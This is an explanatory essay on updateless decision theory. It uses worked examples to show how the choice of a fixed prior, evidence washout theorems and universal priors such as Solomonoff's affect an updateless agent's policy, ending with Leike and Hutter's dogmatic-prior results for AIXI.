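# Which prior an updateless agent should commit to, and how early

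## What does it mean to choose a policy from a prior?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Most decision theories assume that the agent revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and acts on the revised beliefs. An updateless agent instead uses one fixed set of beliefs, its prior, to choose a complete plan, its policy, for everything it might observe. It keeps to that plan even after learning things that would have led it to choose another. The idea took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, as an answer to puzzles in which somebody predicts what the agent will do. Such puzzles usually specify the agent's beliefs, but outside a puzzle the agent needs another source for them. Because an updateless agent keeps the same beliefs once it has fixed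 them, it matters a great deal which beliefs it uses and when it stops revising them.

### Credences, expected utility and policies

A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes something. Credences over a set of mutually exclusive possibilities form a probability distribution when they add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence. The agent sets its credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The agent's prior is the distribution it held before the evidence arrived, so the credences it reaches today are its prior for tomorrow's evidence.

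To choose an action, the agent needs utilities as well as beliefs. Utilities are numbers that measure how much it prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone who must decide whether to take an umbrella on a long walk and thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps her dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take the umbrella, because 5 is greater than 4.

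Now let her hear a weather forecast before she sets out, and let her prior cover the forecast and the weather together:

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It stays dry | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two possible forecasts and two actions, she has four policies. Always taking the umbrella is worth 5 and always leaving it is worth 4, as before. Taking it only after a forecast of rain is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6. Taking it only after a forecast of dry weather is worth 3. If she had to write down her plan the night before, she would plan to take the umbrella only after a forecast of rain.

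She would do the same thing if she made no plan, waited for the forecast and updated. After a dry forecast, her credence in rain falls to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so leaving the umbrella is worth 7.5 and taking it is worth 5. After a forecast of rain, her credence rises to about 0.83, and leaving the umbrella is worth only about 1.7. The two methods agree because a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each forecast, and each term depends only on what she does after that forecast. She can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately, and updating rescales a term without changing which action maximizes it. Planning in advance and deciding on the spot can lead to different actions only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens to her after a different one.

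### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described a case of that sort in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and hands over $1,000 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. The agent first hears of all this when the coin has already landed, and there will be no second round. The coin came up heads. Should the agent pay? (In Nesov's original the prize was $10,000 and the sides of the coin were the other way round.)

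From the point of view of someone who does not yet know how the coin will land, and whose utility is simply money, the two policies compare as follows:

Pay after heads: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450

Refuse after heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once the agent has seen heads and updated, it gives the tails branch probability zero, so it expects to lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. It therefore refuses, although before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. Its utilities are the same at both times, and its preference changes only because it stops counting the tails branch.

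An updating agent with advance warning could avoid this problem. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega, which makes paying $100 after heads cheaper than refusing. But the agent in the story gets no warning and can't sign a contract beforehand, so whether it pays depends on how it makes decisions. Paying can also have the higher expected value in advance when Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega's prediction is right with probability *q* whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse, this holds whenever *q* is above 0.55.

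People still disagree about whether paying is rational. One reader of Nesov's post argued that anyone who wants to be the kind of person who pays in this situation should pay when it arises. Another objected that the coin had already landed and that handing over $100 could not make the $10,000 any more likely. The objection has force, and Stastny, in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), grants that acting updatelessly means, to a first approximation, doing something one currently judges to be bad. The old prior is the whole justification for paying, so an agent that accepts the objection and refuses has no further use for it here.

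### The updateless rule

Let *w* stand for a branch, meaning one of the possible courses of events, and let P0(*w*) be the weight that the fixed prior gives it. Let U(*w*, π) be the utility of the way *w* turns out if the agent follows policy π. The updateless rule is to choose

π* = the policy π that maximises Σ P0(*w*) · U(*w*, π), summing over all branches *w*,

and then, on observing *x*, to do whatever π* assigns to *x*. An updating agent that observes *x* instead looks for the best single action, using P0(*w* | *x*), the same prior conditioned on *x*. In the updateless rule an observation picks out a line of the plan and never removes a branch from the sum. P0 is the agent's standpoint, the distribution from which it evaluates its policies.

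Wei Dai proposed this approach in August 2009 in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai modeled the agent as a program with preferences about how a list of other programs will run, each of which might be the universe it lives in. When the agent receives an input, it returns the output with the highest expected utility over the whole list.

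Dai's first version chose outputs one at a time, and in February 2010 Dai replaced it with one that chooses the entire mapping from inputs to outputs. An example shows why. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have made the same choice after the opposite result. An agent that optimises each answer separately can settle on $10 both times, if it expects that it would have chosen $10 after the opposite result. An agent that compares whole policies finds that choosing $20 either way is best. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. In the later version, the agent calculates its best mapping without using any input, then looks up the output for the input it received. McAllister's formula is also a little more general than the one above, because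 it lets the probability of a course of events depend on the policy.

The agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's example, it draws balls one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, it states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the color that appears. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. An updating agent would state the same probabilities. The two agree because, as with the umbrella, nothing the agent does after one sequence of draws affects its score after another.

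### Where the 50-50 comes from

When Dai applies the rule to counterfactual mugging, each branch gets a weight of 0.5 because the coin in the story is fair. In general, Dai treats the weights as part of the agent's design, one of the two parts of a description of its preferences, and does not derive them from anything.

Which policy is better can depend on the probabilities in the prior. With the stakes above, paying beats refusing only if 1,000 × P0(tails) is greater than 100 × P0(heads), that is, if P0(heads) is below 10/11, or about 0.91. Under a prior that gives heads a probability of 0.95, the paying policy is worth −$45, so an agent with that prior can refuse to pay and still be fully updateless.

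Nesov's post stipulates that the coin is deterministic and would land the same way in practically every version of the world. The probability of 0.5 therefore describes the agent's ignorance, not a property of the coin. An observer with precise measurements of the toss could have been nearly certain of heads while the coin was in the air, and would then have chosen a policy from a different prior.

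*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a July 2009 LessWrong post by MBlume, raised the difficulty by replacing the coin with a marble, either red or blue, in an urn. If the marble is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units of utility; if it is red, Omega gives 1,000 units to an agent that would have paid on blue. The agent has investigated the marble's color for years, and its credence has moved up and down. Other people have been running a prediction market on the same question, and Omega shows the agent the price history. The agent must choose which of these probabilities to use in calculating whether to pay. Suppose its credence in blue was 0.3 at age twenty and 0.6 at forty. Being disposed to pay is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 400 units by the earlier credence and −200 by the later one. One commenter gave the ordinary advice to use all available information, but that includes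 Omega's report that the marble is blue, and an agent that uses the report is updating again.

The prior has to cover which predictor the agent will meet, as well as the coin or the marble. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and rewards anyone who would have turned Omega down. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, and let No-mega's reward be $1,000. The paying policy is then worth $450 × (1 − *p*) and the refusing policy $1,000 × *p*. Another reader of the post worked out that paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, about 0.31. Textbook versions of counterfactual mugging implicitly set *p* to zero. An updating agent that meets Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent still has to count the No-mega branch at whatever weight its standpoint gives it.

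### Which distribution, and as of when

MBlume's question combines two choices. The first is which distribution to use. The agent and the prediction market may have seen much the same evidence and still disagree because they started from different priors. The second is which moment to judge from. The agent at twenty and the agent at forty may share a prior and differ only in what they have learned. If P is a starting distribution and *e* is everything the agent has observed up to time *t*, the standpoint is P conditioned on *e*, so both P and *t* must be chosen. An agent that sets *t* to the present every time it acts is an ordinary updating agent. An earlier *t* puts more branches into the sum, but the agent then has less information about which of them are worth counting, and an early mistake may stay in force.

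Philosophers have long debated how to choose P, which they call the problem of the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Coherence alone does little to constrain predictions, because some coherent priors lead a person who has seen a hundred black ravens to expect the next one to be black, and others do not.

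Only agents that stop updating have to choose *t*, and Stastny's essay shows how this choice arises for an agent that was not built updateless. Such an agent might notice that it would gain from commitments like the one in counterfactual mugging, and resolve to act from then on as it would have wanted to commit at the time of the resolution. It would then judge policies by what it believed at that time. If it already knew that the coin had landed heads, the resolution would not require it to pay. Stastny lists how to choose a prior among the issues that remain open even for someone who accepts updateless decision theory.

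Dai has also grown more doubtful. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was unsure whether the theory is on the right track. In the comments, Dai said that "it's subjective" would be a pretty unsatisfying answer to how to choose the prior in a related theory. The commenter developing that theory replied that the prior is plainly subjective, since an agent does better the more weight its prior gives to the world it is in, and no prior is best for every world.

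The main candidates for the standpoint are these:

- A universal prior covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.
- The agent can use the beliefs it had when it came into existence, however it got them.
- An ur-prior is a hypothetical credence function, which nobody need ever have held, that represents the agent's standards of evidence before any evidence.
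- A prior ignorant of mathematics leaves open even facts that computation alone could settle, so that a distant digit of pi can play the part of Omega's coin.
- The agent can learn for a while first and fix the beliefs it has reached by then.
- An AI system could take over the beliefs of the people who build it or the people it acts for.

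## Why does evidence not wash out an updateless agent's prior?

For an updating agent, the choice among these candidates might matter little in the end. Agents that start from different priors tend to reach similar beliefs once they have seen enough of the same evidence, a tendency called washout. Belot notes in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that some philosophers use this tendency to answer the complaint that Bayesian priors are too subjective. Updateless agents can't always rely on washout. Two of them may come to agree about everything that has happened and everything that is likely to happen next, and still act differently because their priors gave different weights to events that never took place.

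### How updating agents come to agree

The effect of evidence is easiest to see in odds. The odds on a hypothesis against a rival are the probability of the one divided by the probability of the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule then becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

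Suppose a coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time. A doubter gives the three-quarters hypothesis a credence of 0.01, and a believer gives it 0.99. Each head multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so 20 tosses with 15 heads and 5 tails multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The doubter's odds go from 99 to 1 against to about 596 to 1 in favor, which is a credence of 0.998. The believer's odds go from 99 to 1 in favor to almost 6 million to 1. The gap between their credences shrinks from 0.98 to less than 0.002.

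The believer's odds began 9,801 times as large as the doubter's, and they still are, because the same likelihood ratio multiplied both. The difference between the priors remains, but the evidence has pushed both agents' probabilities so close to the same end of the scale that a factor of 9,801 in the odds makes almost no difference to them. That is good enough for an agent that acts only on its current probabilities.

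If the doubter had started with a credence of exactly zero, no evidence would have raised it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. The general theorems on washout all need some condition that excludes cases like this.

### What Doob, Blackwell and Dubins proved

Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem, proved in full in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), gives conditions under which an agent's credence converges to the truth. An unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin, governs a series of independent observations, and different values of the parameter produce different distributions of data, so observations can tell them apart. If the true value is drawn from the agent's own prior, then with probability 1 the agent's credence concentrates in smaller and smaller neighborhoods of that value as the data come in. Equivalently, the agent finds the truth for every true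 value outside some set that its prior gives probability zero.

The set of exceptions may be very large. An agent that puts its whole prior on one value satisfies the theorem but will be wrong if any other value is the true one. Miller replies that this shows only that the agent chose its prior badly. If there are finitely many unknowns and the prior has positive density over all their possible values, the exceptions have zero volume. But Miller grants that no one can use the theorem to determine whether a given value is an exception, a drawback that *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also stresses.

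In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agreement that needs neither a parameter nor independent observations. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, explains it. Let P and Q be two agents' priors over endless streams of data, and suppose P gives positive probability to every event that Q does. The agent with prior Q can then be certain that the two sets of forecasts will merge, meaning that the total variation distance, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, shrinks to zero. For both agents to be certain of this, neither may rule out what the other thinks possible. The theorem covers forecasts about the whole future as well as the next observation. In a coin example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the agents end up close even on whether more than half of the remaining flips will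 land heads.

The condition requires more than agreement about which finite runs of evidence are possible. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Both think every finite run of tosses is possible. But one is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 0.5 and the other is sure it will be 0.6, so the total variation distance between their beliefs stays at its maximum of 1 however many tosses they see. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for merging.

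A QuantEcon lecture simulates a milder disagreement. A skeptic initially expects heads on 11% of tosses and an optimist on 89%, but both spread their credence over every possible bias. The coin's true chance of heads is 65%. After 600 tosses, 64.3% of them heads, the skeptic's probability for heads on the next toss is about 0.635 and the optimist's about 0.647. The total variation distance has fallen more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because the two still differ over the coin's exact long-run frequency. By the lecture's approximation, it is about 5.85/√*n* after *n* tosses, so it would take over 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

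The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains the merging in this simulation. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover it, because both agents gave probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) observes that, on a Bayesian reading, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns only what a Bayesian believes will happen.

### Where washout fails even for updating agents

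When the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with a coin or a die, an agent that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth will converge on the truth. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes how this can fail when the number of outcomes is infinite. Freedman had shown in 1963 that a prior can give positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth and still lead the agent to become certain of something false. Bayesians tended to answer that nobody would use such a prior.

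Diaconis and Freedman examined a prior that a statistician had proposed for practical use. The task is to estimate a fixed quantity from noisy measurements when the errors follow an unknown but symmetric pattern. The agent puts a bell-shaped prior on the quantity and a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading probability over unknown distributions, on the errors. For some error patterns, the estimate never stops jumping between two wrong values, one above the truth and one equally far below it, even though the simple average of the measurements would have converged on the true value. They conclude that the data overwhelm the details of the prior in problems with few unknowns, but that with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." An updateless agent's prior covers whole courses of events, so it has a great many unknowns.

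They also connected Doob's question to Blackwell and Dubins's. Under some continuity conditions, a prior leads to the truth for every value of the parameter if and only if agents with any other prior are sure that their forecasts will merge with those of an agent who holds it, in a weaker sense than total variation. So an agent whose prior can fail to lead to the truth can't expect its forecasts to merge with everyone else's.

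Belot has a different complaint, that Bayesian agents have to be too sure of success. Suppose an agent sees an infinite string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole string is periodic. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with both answers. Belot calls the agent open-minded if, after any finite stretch, some continuation would bring its credence that the string is periodic to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. For any open-minded agent, there is a string that makes it change its mind infinitely often. The string begins with digits that bring the agent's credence to at least one half, continues with digits that bring it below one half, and keeps alternating in this way forever.

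Belot proves that open-minded agents fail on strings that are typical in the topological sense, and that every prior fails on infinitely many strings. No other method of guessing would do better. Belot criticizes these agents for overconfidence, not for failing, because each assigns probability zero to its own failure and the rules of Bayesianism do not allow a higher probability.

Several philosophers have replied to Belot. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* argues that the worry largely goes away for agents that learn from a large but finite number of observations. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who reject this rule may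 doubt that they will reach the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the modest credences proposed by Elga, and by Nielsen and Stewart, can converge to certainty in a falsehood. *Pride and Probability* finds several classes of problems in which Bayesians typically reach the truth, but proves that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems in which they typically don't.

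For an agent that has to act, the reply about finite observations is the most useful of these, since nobody acts after infinitely many. It leaves open how many observations are enough. Diaconis and Freedman expected the endless jumping in their example to appear in large finite samples too, when there are many unknowns. Some priors even keep an updating agent from gathering the evidence that would correct them. Still, in simple problems with plenty of shared data, evidence does wash out the prior, and an updating agent can usually be a little careless about which prior it starts with.

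### When an updateless agent follows the evidence too

An updateless agent gets the same benefit as long as its branches do not interact. Let *x* be an observation, and let u(*a*, *x*) be the expected utility of taking action *a* after *x*, averaged over whatever *x* leaves uncertain. Suppose that what happens after *x* depends on what the agent does after *x* and on nothing it would have done after some other observation. The value of a policy π is then

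V(π) = Σ P0(*x*) · u(π(*x*), *x*), summing over all observations *x*.

As in the umbrella example, the agent can maximize each term separately, so it chooses the same actions as an updating agent. The weight P0(*x*), if nonzero, does not affect which action is best after *x*.

In problems of this kind, two updateless agents with different priors behave like two updating agents with those priors, and come to act alike as their forecasts merge. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agents' forecasts are within a total variation distance of δ, their estimates of how much better one action is than another differ by at most 2δ. So if either agent estimates that one action is better than another by more than 2δ, both agents prefer it. Most everyday decisions, like the umbrella, are at least approximately problems of this kind.

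Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it would have made in advance, and say it satisfies consequentialism if it ignores outcomes that can no longer happen. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that both properties are compatible with maximizing expected utility and updating by Bayes' rule. In counterfactual mugging, however, an agent can satisfy only one of them. The updating agent satisfies consequentialism but abandons its plan, while the updateless agent carries out its plan by giving weight to an outcome that can no longer happen.

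### When one branch depends on another

Now suppose that the agent has observed *e*, and that its action after *e* also changes what happens in another branch, *d*. Write v(*a*, *d*) for the utility in *d* if the agent is disposed to take action *a* after *e*. The part of the policy's value that depends on *a* is

P0(*e*) · u(*a*, *e*) + P0(*d*) · v(*a*, *d*).

Dividing by P0(*e*) does not change which action comes out best, and leaves

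u(*a*, *e*) + *r* · v(*a*, *d*), where *r* = P0(*d*) / P0(*e*).

The number *r* is the weight the agent gives the other branch, *d*, relative to the branch it is in, *e*. An updating agent that has seen *e* gives *d* a probability of zero, so it uses *r* = 0 and maximizes u(*a*, *e*) alone. An updateless agent uses *r* = P0(*d*)/P0(*e*), where P0 is its fixed prior. Further evidence that *e* happened raises the agent's credence in *e* but doesn't change P0(*e*) or P0(*d*), so *r* stays the same.

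In the standard mugging, *e* is heads and *d* is tails, and the condition that the prior for heads be below 10/11 means that *r* must be above 1/10 for paying to be better. Take one pair of agents with a prior of 0.5 for heads and another with a prior of 0.95, and show all four of them that the coin came up heads:

| Agent | Prior for heads | Credence in heads now | *r* | Value of paying | Action |
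|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −$100 | Refuses |
| Updating | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | −$100 | Refuses |
| Updateless | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | $450 | Pays |
| Updateless | 0.95 | 1 | 1/19 | −$45 | Refuses |

(The updating agents value paying after the toss, and the updateless agents value it from their priors.)

The two updating agents disagreed before the toss and now agree completely. The two updateless agents also agree that the coin landed heads, but one still wants to pay and the other to refuse. Neither is making a mistake about the evidence. They differ only over how much weight tails deserved before anyone looked, and more evidence of heads has no bearing on that.

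The difference affects what the agents do only at some stakes. If Omega asks for $100 and offers a prize of R dollars, paying is better when the prior for heads is below R/(R + 100). The agent with a prior of 0.5 pays for any prize above $100, and the agent with a prior of 0.95 pays only for a prize above $1,900. Both would pay for Nesov's original prize of $10,000. For a prize between $100 and $1,900, only the first agent pays, and the two would differ again each time Omega came back with another offer in that range that depended on the same toss.

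The skeptic and the optimist from the QuantEcon simulation show that agents can disagree in this way even after their forecasts have nearly merged. Before the first toss, the skeptic gave the exact record of 600 tosses that later occurred only about 1/59 of the probability that the optimist gave it. Updating removes this factor from their forecasts, because each agent divides by its own probability for the record. The proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires the ratio between those two probabilities to converge to a positive number, which need not be 1. Suppose both agents are updateless, and what they do after this record also affects another branch to which their priors gave the same weight. Their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but relative to the branch with this record, the other branch counts about 59 times as much for the skeptic as for the optimist.

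An agent can update its forecasts and still keep its prior weights. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, part of a series of posts on a version of updateless decision theory, describes a rule for this from infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which the agent plans for the worst case among a set of environments. After each observation the agent conditions in the usual way, but also stores the prior probability of that observation and the expected utility contributed by the cases where it doesn't occur. In the mugging, an agent with a prior of 0.5 would store the 0.5 for heads and a contribution from tails of $500 if it is disposed to pay and nothing if it isn't. Its expected value for paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + $500 = $450, the same as before the toss. Ordinary conditioning discards both stored quantities, which is why it lets agents with different priors converge.

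### Evidence that both branches share

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a post by a self-described outsider to the theory's development, treats this as a serious objection to updateless agents. Its author thinks that reasonable priors will eventually agree in practice, but that updatelessness "throws that argument out the window" and is likely to make any fault in the prior much worse. The objection holds for evidence that distinguishes the interacting branches, but it is too strong if it is also meant to cover evidence they share.

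Suppose that before Omega tosses the coin, the agent sees a record *s* of earlier tosses of the same coin. And suppose that after tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done after heads *with the same record in hand*. The two branches that affect each other are then "*s* and heads" and "*s* and tails", and

*r* = P0(*s* and tails) / P0(*s* and heads) = P0(tails | *s*) / P0(heads | *s*).

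The probability of *s* cancels, leaving the odds that an updating agent would have given just before the toss. So in this case the updateless agent does learn from the record.

A record of earlier tosses can be enough to lead two updateless agents with different priors to the same choice. If Omega offers $500, an agent pays when its probability for heads is below 5/6, or about 0.83. Without a record, the skeptic's prior for heads is 0.11 and the optimist's is 0.89, so the skeptic would pay and the optimist would refuse. After both have seen the 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads are 0.635 and 0.647, and both pay. When the next toss comes up heads, neither agent updates on it, because that observation separates the branches.

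The same calculation helps with MBlume's marble, where the agent's credence in blue was 0.3 at age twenty and 0.6 at forty, after years of research. Which number it should use depends on what Omega imagines when the marble is red, which MBlume's story does not specify. If Omega imagines the agent seeing a blue marble with exactly the research notes it has now, the notes are shared evidence and cancel, so the agent should use 0.6 and refuse to pay. But research on a blue marble would probably have gone differently. If Omega imagines the notes the agent would have made then, the chance of getting any particular set of notes from a blue marble multiplies both the cost of paying and the reward. The ratio goes back to 0.7/0.3, the odds of red to blue before the research began, and the agent should pay.

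## Should the agent use a universal or simplicity prior?

Where branches interact, an updateless agent can end up keeping its starting odds even after it sees evidence. It would be convenient if those odds did not depend on anyone's opinions or history. The best-known attempt to supply such odds uses computer programs.

### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other if it has the right program, and give it a random program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string of data *x* is the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*:

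M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summing over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

Here |*p*| is the length of the program in bits. The coin produces any particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 and a particular 30-bit program with probability about one in a billion. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. The shortest program for something usually contributes a large part of the sum, and the length of that program is the thing's Kolmogorov complexity.

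The universal prior gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, so the truth starts with a nonzero probability if it is computable. The prior also seems not to belong to any particular agent, since it is defined only in terms of programs and their lengths. Any prior has to favor some hypotheses over others. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that learning is impossible without assumptions about the world, because in a uniformly random world the past gives no information about the future.

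Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most 1,000 programs can have a credence of 1/1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. There are infinitely many programs, so beyond some length they must all fall below that threshold, or any other. This argument still permits a prior that prefers longer programs up to a million bits and shorter ones after that. The case for halving the weight with each extra bit is that fair coin tosses treat all infinite input strings alike, and a short program gets more weight only because more of those strings begin with it. However, what each string does still depends on which machine runs it.

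### World-programs and their weights

Solomonoff's prior fits easily into updateless decision theory because Dai described possible worlds as programs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent's utility function covers combinations of ways the programs on its list might run. If what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, its preferences reduce to a probability and a utility function for each program. When an input arrives, the agent can ignore programs that never call it with that input and don't otherwise depend on its answer.

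Dai left these probabilities open. In 2010, the LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* gave Solomonoff's prior as the most general choice of weights, which the agent would "never update at all." In the comments, one reader thought the universal prior was wrong for most preferences, including human ones. Another did not consider it part of the theory itself, which can use any prior and uses small, specialized ones in toy problems.

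People who give Omega's coin equal weights aren't really using Solomonoff's prior. They don't know whether the heads world or the tails world has the shorter program, and they turn that ignorance into a probability of 0.5. Solomonoff's prior leaves no such uncertainty about program lengths or the digits of pi, because its definition takes the output of every program as given. Some people interpret the weights as how much the agent cares about each world rather than as probabilities, which makes the choice of universal Turing machine a matter of preference.

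The prior also gives probability zero to worlds that no program can simulate. One commenter reported Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer that someone who uses such a prior is trying to outperform all computable agents and need not believe that the universe is computable. That answer is good for a predictor, but an updateless agent with this prior never gives any weight to what happens in an uncomputable world.

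### What a change of machine does

The shortest program for an object may take 300 bits on one machine and 320 on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines lengthens an object's shortest program by at most the length of the translator, however complicated the object is.

For a predictor, that is reassuring. Take the squared gap between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and add up these gaps over an endless sequence. Solomonoff proved that if the true source has a complexity of K bits, the expected total is at most K × ln 2 / 2. The bound is about 104 for a 300-bit source and about 111 for a 320-bit source. The 20 extra bits raise it by only 7, spread over infinitely many predictions. (The comfort has limits, since the translator between two awkward machines could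 be longer than all the data anyone will ever see.)

For an updateless agent, 20 bits can matter far more. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 in one world and pays a prize in another, and that the two worlds have different laws and so need different programs. If the shortest program carries nearly all of each world's weight, three machines might give these results:

| Program for the world where Omega asks | Program for the world where Omega pays | *r* | Smallest prize worth paying for |
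|---|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | 300 bits | 1 | $100 |
| 300 bits | 320 bits | 1/1,048,576 | About $105 million |
| 320 bits | 300 bits | 1,048,576 | About a hundredth of a cent |

As before, *r* is the weight of the other branch relative to the agent's own, and it doesn't change when the agent learns which world it is in. With 20-bit translators, one world's program may grow by 20 bits while the other's shrinks by 20. This 40-bit shift changes *r* by a factor of about a trillion.

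Real differences between languages can be larger still. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives program lengths for Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule for switching the cells of a grid on and off. The program takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The longest is 720 bits longer than the shortest, and 2^720 has 217 digits.

Some decisions are less sensitive to the choice of machine. If the two branches are the same world except for one coin toss, their programs have almost everything in common, and the common part cancels in *r* just as shared evidence does. The machine matters most when the interacting branches differ in their laws or in what inhabits them. Even an updating agent still depends on the machine to some extent. No observation can distinguish our physics from a perfect simulation of it inside some simpler universe, so the agent keeps its prior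 odds between those two hypotheses, and those odds depend on the machine.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage a badly chosen machine can do even to an agent that updates. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all computable environments, updates it on its observations, and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

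The construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's original prior predicts as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first departure, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. They then build a new prior with a weight of 1/2 on this environment and ε/2 on the original prior, where ε is a small positive number. The new prior is still universal because every computable environment has some weight.

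If ε = 0.01, the threatening environment has a probability of about 0.99 after rescaling, and all other environments share about 0.0099. An agent that departs from the policy of doing nothing can therefore expect a reward of at most 0.0099, even if all the other environments give the maximum. So it will keep doing nothing as long as it expects to average more than 0.01 that way, although it might have earned 0.9 by acting. Experience doesn't correct this, because the threatening environment and the original prior make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so no observation changes their relative weights.

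With such a prior, AIXI can do worse than chance. Leike and Hutter imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy scores 1/3, while random guessing scores 1/2. The result doesn't depend on including every computable environment. In Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), each environment gets a twin that behaves identically under the chosen policy but punishes any departure from it, and the prior gives the twin much more weight.

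Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent with two possible actions that lives for *m* steps. The universal Turing machine that defines the prior treats the first *m* bits of every program as a mask that decides which of the agent's actions to reverse. All masks are equally likely, so nothing the agent does affects what it expects to observe, and every policy is optimal.

These constructions undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter measure a policy's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. AIXI is also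 Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

AIXI updates, so these failures don't come from updatelessness, but an updateless agent with the same prior would fail in the same way. Rewards in this setting depend only on what the agent actually does, so both agents would choose the same policy. Forcing either agent to disobey once would help, because the first positive reward would refute the threat. Leike and Hutter discuss agents with extra exploration built in, though one of these agents has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

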